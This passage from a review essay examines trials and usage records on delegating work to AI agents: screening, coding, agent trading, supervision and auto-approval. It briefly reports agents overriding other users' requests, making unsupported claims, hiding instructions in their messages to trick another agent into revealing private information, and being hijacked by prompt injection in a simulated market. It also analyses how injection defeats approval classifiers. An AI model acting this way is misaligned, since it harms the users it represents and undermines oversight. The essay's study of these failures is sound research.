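Automatic eye screening has since spread. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer of the first such system approved by American regulators reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it. The manufacturer also accepts liability by contract, which the review calls exceptional. This gives it a reason to look for mistakes that the clinics no longer look for. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial in which 100% of the young people in the AI group were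 screened. These examinations might not otherwise have happened, so the trial provides much evidence about access to screening but little about specialists' time. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that once clinicians stop reading the images, their corrections no longer provide regular feedback on how well the system is doing.

### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

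In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. They look at hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a shortage of people to do the work.

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to reduce double reading of mammograms, but a radiologist still read every scan. The AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also use the system's findings as they read. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan.

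In the AI group, screening needed 44% less reading and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by a panel of experts. A person still reads every scan at least once, so this design can save at most half the readings. A saving of 44% implies that two people read about one scan in eight.

Recalling more women for further tests could use up some of the time saved. Sánchez describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% when they used AI and 2.0% when they did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For every 1,000 women, the programme would save about 880 readings but carry out about 2 more sets of tests.

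Removing the second reader might still have caused screening to miss more cancers. The best evidence is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. In the final results, published in 2026, they were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial ruled out a substantial increase, as it was designed to do. The share of cancers caught by screening was 6.7 percentage points higher in the AI group, with no increase in false alarms.

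The improvement may be smaller than the number of extra cancers suggests. These figures imply that interval cancers fell from about 1.8 to 1.6 per 1,000 women, while screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared before the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel is more optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful.

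MASAI is a large practical test of the economists' advice to concentrate reviews where they matter most. How well this works depends on how well the software sorts the mammograms. In a later study of past mammograms, the trial's version of the software gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so about one in eight would have depended on a single reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of these cancers, but both versions gave it to fewer than half of the interval cancers.

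A programme can also use the same technology to add checking. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the system could send a scan to their joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists plus the AI did better than the conventional arrangement. The added check may well be worth the money, but it doesn't free up any of the radiologists' attention.

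### Developers with and without AI

Software trials are harder to interpret because tasks differ and the tools change within months. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task, and those with AI features finished it significantly faster.

A year later, METR got the opposite result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted large savings. Because the study included so few developers, the size of the slowdown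 is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 2% to 40%.

The completion times included the time developers spent instructing the AI, reading its output and fixing it. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) reports that METR attributed the slowdown partly to this extra reviewing and correcting. The developers also knew the projects well, which left less time to save. They mostly used AI inside a code editor, with models that are now far out of date, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of handing a whole task to a current agent. The developers' mistaken impression is still relevant, because better models do not necessarily make people better at judging how long they have worked.

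METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but within six months the researchers no longer trusted its results. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that many more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also changed who volunteered.

Refusals like these make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI would save five developers 40% of their time and another five nothing, an average of 20%. If three of the first five refuse to work without it, the average among the remaining seven falls to 11%. METR estimated that its newly recruited developers saved 4% of their time, with a plausible range from a 15% saving to a 9% loss. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in the first trial.

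Delegation also made time harder to measure, because some developers now had several agents working at once. If a developer starts three agents at nine and all three tasks are finished by ten, recording an hour for each task gives three hours of work, even though the developer spent at most one hour and may have spent part of it on something else.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, avoids these difficulties by giving everyone AI and counting only active human time. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. People can check progress on this task by timing the program. A better model might save less time on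 tasks where someone has to read and judge the output. Because the pilot compared only the two models, it doesn't show how either compares with working without AI.

These trials measure how long a task takes the person doing it, but in most companies a colleague reviews new code before anyone uses it. If an agent helps a developer write twice as many changes, the colleague may have twice as much to read. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a literature review, cites records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams up to May 2026. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change grew several times faster. These increases are percentages of different starting amounts, so they don't show that the extra checking outweighed the gains. There was also no comparison group, so the agents may not be the cause.

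A trial that included the reviewers would have to randomise whole teams, much as the researchers in Bangladesh randomised whole clinic days. A company that plans to introduce coding agents everywhere could do this cheaply with a staggered rollout, drawing lots to decide which teams get them first. It could then compare the total human time spent in the early teams, including reviews and repairs, with the total in the teams still waiting. Nobody would have to give up AI permanently, so fewer people might refuse to take part.

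### Working alongside an agent

Delegation also changes how people talk to their work partners. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned people to make advertisements with another person or an AI agent. Those working with an agent wrote more about the task and sent fewer social messages. They spent more of their effort telling the agent what to produce and less editing the text themselves. They completed more advertisements per person, with better text but worse pictures.

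The link between messages and output also depended on whether the partner was a human or an AI. Ju and Aral analysed 2,041 participants who had sent at least one message and had at least one rated advertisement. In human–AI teams, compared with human teams, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of task messages was associated with about half an advertisement more per person, and the same rise in the share of social and emotional messages with about half an advertisement less. These are largely one finding, because a bigger share of one kind of message leaves a smaller share for the other.

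The experiment randomly assigned people to work with an agent, but they chose what to write to it. It therefore can't show that dropping small talk makes people more productive. People who already had a clear idea of the advertisement may have both given more instructions and finished sooner. Small talk may also have benefits that a count of advertisements leaves out. Two people who meet for one task lose little by skipping it, though the loss may be greater for colleagues who will need each other's help next month.

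If each member of a group uses their own agent, the agents have to coordinate too. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users in four settings with shared resources, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, groups did worse with a separate agent for each user than with one agent for everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them, and larger teams tended to stall.

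The remedies were familiar from human groups. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget. Preventing them from placing a food order until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did. Real users might have noticed some of these problems and stepped in, though that would have taken some of the attention they hoped to save.

### Agents that trade for people

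Economists such as Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make buying and selling cheaper, but an agent that costs almost nothing to use can still get a bad deal. In an early trial at Anthropic, an agent managing a small office shop did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15.

In Anthropic's later *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded on behalf of 69 employees who had volunteered. Each employee spent less than ten minutes telling an AI interviewer what they wanted to sell and buy, and received a budget of $100. The agents then bargained with each other without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

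The researchers also ran three versions of the market in which the deals did not count. In two of them, they randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

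The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice that they had done worse. On a seven-point scale where the middle means fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for the stronger agent's deals and 4.06 for the weaker agent's. Participants also ranked the complete results of the four markets. Of the 28 who had the stronger agent in one mixed market and the weaker one in the other, 17 ranked the stronger agent's results higher and 11 the weaker agent's. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in three.

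Participants may have cared more about what they bought than about a few dollars, especially as most of the deals were hypothetical. But they saw all four results side by side. Someone using an agent in an ordinary market sees only their own agent's result, so a poor bargain is much harder to recognise.

Asking for confirmation before each purchase would have prevented some mistakes. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which he would surely have refused. Confirmation would have helped little with the bicycle, because $38 looks reasonable to a seller who does not know that the buyer would pay $65. People can easily tell whether they want an item, but to find out whether the price is good, they have to do some of the searching and bargaining they had delegated.

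The snowboard example shows that an agent can bargain competently for something its user does not need. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) examined how well agents could predict the preferences of the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude about their reading for about five minutes. An agent then tried to swap the book for one they would enjoy. The employees also ranked ten books, and the agent picked the book its user had ranked higher in 61% of the possible pairs. That is about 27 of the 45 pairs, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing.

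Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It also found that the agents traded well on what they knew, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little. A longer interview might therefore help more than better bargaining, but it would take more of the user's time. Five minutes seems about right for a free book, but an hour could be sensible for someone looking for a flat.

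Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference in either trial. In Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no reliable effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave those instructions. In Project Swap, agents with tough instructions had a slight advantage, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their users liked less so that everyone would get one, though the users had not necessarily agreed to this. When Anthropic repeated the swaps with different models and instructions, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

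The same report describes how Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School conducted more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. In one, an agent inserted instructions into its own messages to try to trick the other agent into revealing private information.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied similar tricks in a larger market, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Everything in it was simulated, so the researchers could calculate how good each purchase was:

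*benefit to the customer = value × fit − price*

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If a dinner with parking is worth $40 to a customer and the agent finds one for $18, the customer gains $22. A $15 dinner without parking counts as worthless, so the customer loses $15.

The best models came close to the highest possible benefit when they were given the three best matches for each request. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results worsened their choices further. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced the total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of these agents contacted only a few businesses however many they found, although an obvious attraction of delegating a purchase is that an agent can consider far more options than a person would.

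The shopping agents also tended to take the first offer. Depending on the model and the type of business, they chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. If agents behaved like this in a real market, a restaurant would gain more by answering quickly than by improving its food or lowering its prices. Some models were also misled by fake awards or by instructions hidden in a restaurant's description. In some cases, these tricks diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of them.

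The models date from 2025, and newer ones may search and compare better. The experiment also had no human customers to notice a bad choice, though a real customer who got an acceptable dinner at an acceptable price would have little reason to suspect that a better offer had arrived a few seconds later.

### After the work is reorganised

Researchers assign the AI at random and keep the rest of the work unchanged, so a trial can show that the AI caused a difference in the results. Abramoff and colleagues chose a clinic with a permanent queue so that the next patient could take any free place. In a clinic with appointments, the staff would have had to guess in advance how many extra patients to book, and the measured gain would have depended on their guess.

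Over several years, an organisation would change its appointments and staffing, among other things. Shahidi and colleagues expect people first to use agents within existing procedures, then to spend more of their own time on judgment and supervision, and finally to redesign the procedures around agents. Most trials so far belong to the first stage. In Sweden, a screening programme could use the time its radiologists save to see other patients, or it could train fewer radiologists and then might later lack people experienced enough to read a scan alone. New guidelines extend screening to younger and older women, and the extra scans may take up the saved time before anyone has to choose between these options.

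The results of trading trials could change as more people get stronger agents. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when a strong agent sold to a weak one, but $18.63 when both were strong. A seller who is first to pay for a stronger agent may earn a few dollars more per sale. The seller loses much of that advantage once buyers have strong agents too, but everyone still has to pay for them.

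## Usage records of software agents at work

Most field trials are small, because researchers have to recruit people and persuade them to accept random assignment. Companies that sell software agents have logs of millions of ordinary sessions, which record when an agent started and stopped, and when its user approved an action or interrupted. But the logs don't record whether the user was reading the screen, or how long the task would have taken by hand. They are therefore better evidence of how people supervise agents than of how much time people save by using them.

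Two of the most detailed analyses of usage records come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells the coding agent Claude Code. The first covers its customers, and the second covers its employees.

### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) divides each Claude Code session into turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early autumn 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, and it then fell slightly while the number of users doubled.

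Typical use was therefore far from handing over a whole task. A person whose agent finishes after 45 seconds has little time to start anything else. In another report, Anthropic says the average user spends 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

The longest runs grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that the models could already work alone for longer than their users let them, and calls the difference a deployment overhang. It compares the longest runs with the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which METR put at nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, the comparison is weak, because a time horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the model runs, so a 40-minute run might already use all of the model's ability.

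### Approving less and interrupting more

New users let Claude Code run on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience. Beginners who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Users' reasons for interrupting give this explanation some support. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent, which is hard to do without following the work. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

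But the change of setting could produce the whole increase. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't. With auto-approve in 20% of sessions, they interrupt 5% of turns on average (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21%). With auto-approve in 40%, the average is 9%, although nobody has become more watchful. A rate of 21% seems high, so something else probably contributed, perhaps harder tasks. The experienced users were also unusually active. The study covers people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day.

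How much supervision people give up when they switch on auto-approve depends on how carefully they read the agent's requests before. According to Anthropic, users accept 93% of requests, which could reflect either rubber-stamping or careful review. If 7% of requests are bad, users who refuse exactly those have the same acceptance rate as users who refuse 7% at random and let through 93% of the bad ones. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, calls the 93% figure the headline number but argues that the records as a whole are more nuanced than "nobody reviews anything".

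Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A Claude model classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones as involving a person in some way. Anthropic's staff checked a sample and found that the model had sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so people were absent from at least about 13% of actions on the simplest tasks and 33% of those on complex ones.

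This may be thin supervision where mistakes are most likely, but the study counts actions, and a complex task may take hundreds. Someone who approves a plan and then reads the result may still have supervised the agent well while taking part in few of the steps. Anthropic cannot see what its customers check afterwards. Late checks are also less dangerous when somebody can still undo the damage. Only 0.8% of the actions in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

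Some supervision begins when the agent stops to ask a question. Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request. In another 23% it requested missing passwords and access or approval for an action, and the user could have settled some of these before the run. These questions help only when the agent can detect its own uncertainty. In the Microsoft experiment, the agent that could not find the aquarium's youth price guessed it instead of asking.

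Whether experienced users supervise better or just less depends on how many mistakes they miss, which the logs do not record. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Results evidently did not get worse overall as staff intervened less, but this is weak evidence of their skill as supervisors, because a better agent needs less help and a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded. Anthropic's interpretation is plausible for software work, which made up nearly half of the actions in the sample, because programmers can run the code and see if it works. It is less plausible for people who have to read a contract or a medical summary to find out whether it is right.

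### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Anthropic's second study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), covers the company's own staff, almost all of whom delegate tasks to agents. It combines employment records, usage logs, calendars and staff surveys with 17 interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees had started themselves were working six hours for every hour employees worked.

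*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary that sets out the study's methods, gives a ratio of 19 agent hours to one employee hour in the research departments. The calculation adds together the hours of agents running in parallel and leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. It assumes that every employee works 40 hours a week; if they work 50, a ratio of 6 would fall to 4.8. On the other hand, it omits agents that run entirely by themselves, as 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report, points out. The ratio shows how much people delegate but not how much useful work gets done, since an agent may do in an hour what takes a person a day, or spend the hour on something nobody uses.

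Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for people. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck, as the span formula predicts when a person has more agents than they can attend to.

A waiting agent uses almost no computing power, so the 80% represents a loss only if somebody needed the results sooner. A programmer who starts five agents before lunch and reads their results afterwards loses nothing by keeping them waiting. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

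The percentage of time an agent spends waiting also depends on whether nights count. Suppose an agent works for four hours during the day, waits one hour for its user, and then waits another 15 until the user returns the next morning. It has waited 80% of the time, but only one of the 16 waiting hours fell within the working day. If the percentage includes many such nights, users' attention during the day may be much less scarce than the percentage would indicate.

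The employees' complaints are better evidence that attention is scarce. One engineer told the researchers that agents sound as worried about the equivalent of an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. If every request sounds urgent, people have to read them all to find the one that is, which takes up much of their attention. Hochstein attributes this to the agents' poor understanding of what the person is doing, which a human colleague would consider before interrupting.

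### More output than anyone can read

Wilmers and colleagues also calculated how long it would take an employee, at 250 words a minute, to read everything their agents write in a week.

| Department | Hours of reading per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

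An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of the output. The table overstates how much people need to read, since much of the output presumably consists of intermediate steps and drafts that the agent later replaced. It also understates how long a proper check of each page would take, because the 250 words a minute used here is a normal speed for easy prose, and finding a fault in a program or a contract takes longer.

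Employees respond by building tools that read for them, such as an agent that sorts other agents' requests or reviews their work. The share of Claude sessions devoted to this meta-work rose from 10% to 22% in about a year, and reached 29% among infrastructure teams. The 22% is a share of employees' sessions, estimated by an automatic classifier from one-line summaries of 2,000 of them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, wrongly presents it as a share of employees' time. If sessions are equally long, someone who spends ten hours a week in them would spend about two on meta-work.

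Meta-work differs from other supervision because one effort can serve many tasks. If an employee spends ten hours setting up a monitor that saves five minutes of checking per task, it takes 120 tasks to recover that time. With agents that run all day, that may take a week or two. If the team replaces the agents or changes its procedures before then, the monitor will have taken more attention than it saved. Estimates of net time freed that cover only single tasks leave out the hours spent on meta-work.

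Some of the time that agents free up also goes into meetings. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spent 16% more. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now deal with more questions of strategy, which they have to settle by talking. But the company tripled in size over roughly the same period, and people in a larger company usually have more colleagues to coordinate with, whatever tools they use.

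### Fewer openings for beginners

Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share of Anthropic's new technical hires also fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of all its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In other departments, juniors still made up about a quarter of hires. In an April survey, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had hired less because of AI. Managers now look more for judgment and the ability to work independently, and less for knowledge of a particular field.

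The number of juniors can rise even as their share falls. If the technical staff tripled along with the company, 100 people with 21 juniors would have become 300 people with 42. Such fast growth also attracts applicants, so the company can more easily fill its posts with experienced people. The difference between technical and other departments is harder to explain by growth, and it fits the managers' own account. Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring beginners will eventually run out of senior engineers, which is the missing junior loop that Catalini and colleagues describe.

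These numbers are not good evidence of what is typical elsewhere. Anthropic's employees build the agents they use and work under what one of them called "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. The company's revenue was also rising steeply, and it sells the agents being studied. According to Bot Mutiny, the researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives and framing ahead of an expected stock market listing. Anthropic has not published the raw data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

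Wilmers and colleagues think Anthropic could be a leading indicator for other companies. Wilmers and two of those colleagues then conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026). Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. These findings match the pattern at Anthropic, but all 58 companies were Claude customers, and interviews cannot show how much of the slower hiring was due to AI.

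### Engineers who adopted agents and those who had not

Engineers at Anthropic made about five times as many commits (recorded changes to the code) as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not, to separate the effect of agents from other changes. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions.

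The method compares the change in output among engineers who adopted agents with the change among those who did not. Suppose an engineer wrote 1,000 lines a month before adopting agents and 3,000 afterwards, while colleagues without agents went from 1,000 to 1,200 over the same months. The estimated effect is 2,000 minus 200, or 1,800 lines a month. This removes the influence of permanent differences between the groups, such as talent, and of anything that affected the whole company in a given month. The researchers found that adopters added much more code.

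They also point out that adoption was not random. An engineer may start using agents just when a large project begins, and would have written more code that month anyway. The comparison could also overstate the gain from agents. If people without agents have to review the adopters' extra changes, they write less code themselves, and part of the resulting gap between the groups is work that has moved from one person to another.

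To assess quality, the study compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the project. The two did not differ in how much code people deleted within 90 days or how often they reversed a change. The comparison is careful, and the result is encouraging for delegation. However, people can only remove defects they notice, and the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment left most of the silent ones in place. Engineers may also have kept the most delicate parts for themselves.

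Even if quality stays the same, more code means more mistakes. If one change in a hundred has a serious fault, an engineer who goes from 20 changes a month to 100 will produce one serious fault a month instead of one every five months. The people who review and repair the code will see five times as many faults.

### The queue for review

*Vibe Coding* reports that review time grew at other companies, which suggests that reviewers do feel this. Incidents per change also rose, so the additional changes seem to have been worse on average. This conflicts with Anthropic's finding, but the other companies may have less thorough tests or developers with less experience using agents. Incidents, in which something breaks for users, are also a different measure from deletions, since careless work can cause an outage without anyone deleting much code.

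Queues can make review time grow much faster than the work itself. Suppose a team can review ten changes a day and receives eight. If changes arrive at random and take varying lengths of time, the average one is finished half a day after it arrives:

*average time in days = 1 ÷ (changes reviewed per day − changes received per day) = 1 ÷ (10 − 8) = 0.5*

If the team receives 9.5 changes a day, each takes two days on average. The 19% increase in the number of changes makes the process take four times as long, even though the reviewers work no more slowly. Above ten a day, the queue grows until people write less, review less carefully or find another way to check the changes.

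A growing delay therefore shows that the team has used up its spare reviewing capacity, not that agents have made developers less productive. Further gains in writing code will bring little until someone adds more reviewing capacity. Technical systems can also be the limit. Anthropic reports that when the number of changes merged into its code each day grew more than tenfold, the biggest bottleneck in development was source control, the system that stores and combines them. Moving to a new one took five months. A company can buy or build a better system more easily than it can find experienced reviewers.

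### Machines that approve and review

The obvious way to add capacity is to delegate the supervision too. Claude Code's users long had three options, each with a drawback. They could approve actions by hand. They could skip all permission requests, which takes no effort but gives no protection. Or they could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but somebody has to configure each new thing the agent needs, and network access breaks the isolation.

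In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which an AI system decides whether each action may go ahead, and it has since made this the default for many users. In Anthropic's tests, people who approved commands by hand missed most of the dangerous ones that testers had disguised, while auto mode stopped the great majority. Anthropic also reports that serious accidental harm was less common in sessions with auto mode than in those with manual approval, though the two groups of sessions may have involved different people and tasks.

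Yan's experiment tested different mistakes, which may explain why it seems to contradict this. Its AI reviewer did slightly worse than people who decided on every action. Participants had to recognise actions that went beyond what they had asked for, and users know their own wishes better than a reviewer does. Recognising a harmful command in long code takes technical knowledge and patience, and most users reach the limits of both before a machine does. It may make sense for a machine to check for harmful commands and for the user to judge whether actions match what they asked for.

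The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still failed to stop 11% of the dangerous ones. How much this matters depends partly on how many dangerous actions agents attempt. If people miss 80 in every 100 and auto mode misses 11, switching to auto mode lets fewer through, unless agents then attempt more than seven times as many. Such an increase is conceivable at a company where agent hours have overtaken employee hours within a year.

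Willison worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Unlike an accident, prompt injection involves an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting past the approver, 20 attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting what the agent can reach is safer for this kind of risk, because a successful attack then gains little.

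Agents can also review each other's results. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave 23 very hard mathematical problems to agents running the model GPT-6.1 Sol. Independent agents solved 8 of them, and a team of four solved 13. The best arrangement, in which some agents explored alternative approaches and a team checked each promising answer, solved 18. The researchers observed that a simple system tends to settle into one line of reasoning. The best arrangement addresses this both by encouraging alternatives and by checking answers, so review explains only part of the improvement.

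All these agents ran the same model, yet organising them differently more than doubled the number of problems they solved. This is still some evidence against the view that AI reviewers are useless because they share the blind spots of the AI they review. Perhaps an agent that reads an argument afresh notices errors it would have made itself while writing. But 23 problems is a small number, and a mistake in mathematics is easier to demonstrate than a mistake in a business plan.

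A person who relies on agents to review changes also needs to check those agents, and examining a random sample takes the least effort. Suppose a reviewing agent clears 1,000 changes a week, and an engineer carefully examines 50 of them and finds two that are wrong. The best estimate is that 40 of the 1,000 are wrong, but the sample is so small that the true number could be as low as 5 or well over 100. Examining 50 changes every week would narrow the range within a month or two and show whether the reviewing agent is getting worse. Sampling takes a twentieth of the attention that checking everything would, but it leaves most of the mistakes uncorrected.

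### Checking a proof and judging a proposal

Reviewers don't need to sample agents' work when a mechanical check covers all of it. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. It runs to about 13 million lines (Direct Message News, *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat’s Last Theorem*, 2026). A person reading one line a second would need about 90 working weeks to read it.

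Lean checks the proof, so nobody else has to. The researcher still has to make sure that the agents have proved the right statement, but that is easy here because the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. For a theorem about newer and more complicated objects, a person might have to read many pages of definitions, since a mistake in one of them could make the proof correct but irrelevant.

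Mechanical checking also removes the limit on how many agents one person can use. *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that in November, 1,000 agents produced the proof again in 30 hours, with one agent in charge of the other 999 and no human directing them. If each agent had asked a person to check a single step, and each check had taken one minute, the checks would have taken nearly 17 hours. Instead, the agents could check their steps with Lean during the run.

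Lean checks only the proof, so it would not detect that an agent had deleted someone's files or used a computer without permission while reaching a correct result. Martin and colleagues therefore placed the 1,000 agents under several layers of safety controls. Auto mode and sandboxes are meant for supervising how agents act.

Deciding which research is worth doing is among the hardest tasks to check, because no computer can verify the answer and the outcome may take years. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose between two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again.

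Even the experts often disagreed. The estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions and 68% among the judgments they were confident about afterwards. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgments with a gap of at least two points between the proposals, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would make the same choice on these pairs 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and almost all the models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

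With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the test cannot rank the models reliably. Fable 5 also scored 69% on pairs where the two proposals addressed different questions. A reader discussing *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Both AI models and researchers might do better if they could search the literature or run a small experiment, but checking would then take the researchers more effort.

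A deeper problem with using experts' agreement as the standard is that experts could agree and be wrong, and a model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which six models wrote based on the literature up to 2025, with the papers that scientists published in 2026. The models often chose the same topics and methods as the scientists but seldom the same concrete approach. This measure penalises good ideas that no scientist happened to pursue. However, experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those with ideas that appeared in no human paper.

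The experts found that the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. As with job applications, good writing no longer shows which proposals deserve attention. A manager who receives 50 polished proposals from agents may therefore need more time to choose one than a colleague would have needed to suggest it.

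## Surveys, time diaries and interviews about the time saved

Usage logs show when a session ended, but not how the person used the time the agent saved. The person may have gone home early, started another task or tried to understand something a colleague's agent had sent them. To find out, researchers have to ask people, watch them at work or look for changes in their pay and hours.

Most surveys so far cover chat assistants, which people supervise differently from agents. In a 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its models, Anthropic reports that the median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session that does so contains one instruction. People who chat with an assistant therefore seldom have a free hour while it works. Agents could free far more time than these surveys suggest, but also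 leave people far more to check at the end.

### An hour a week in Denmark

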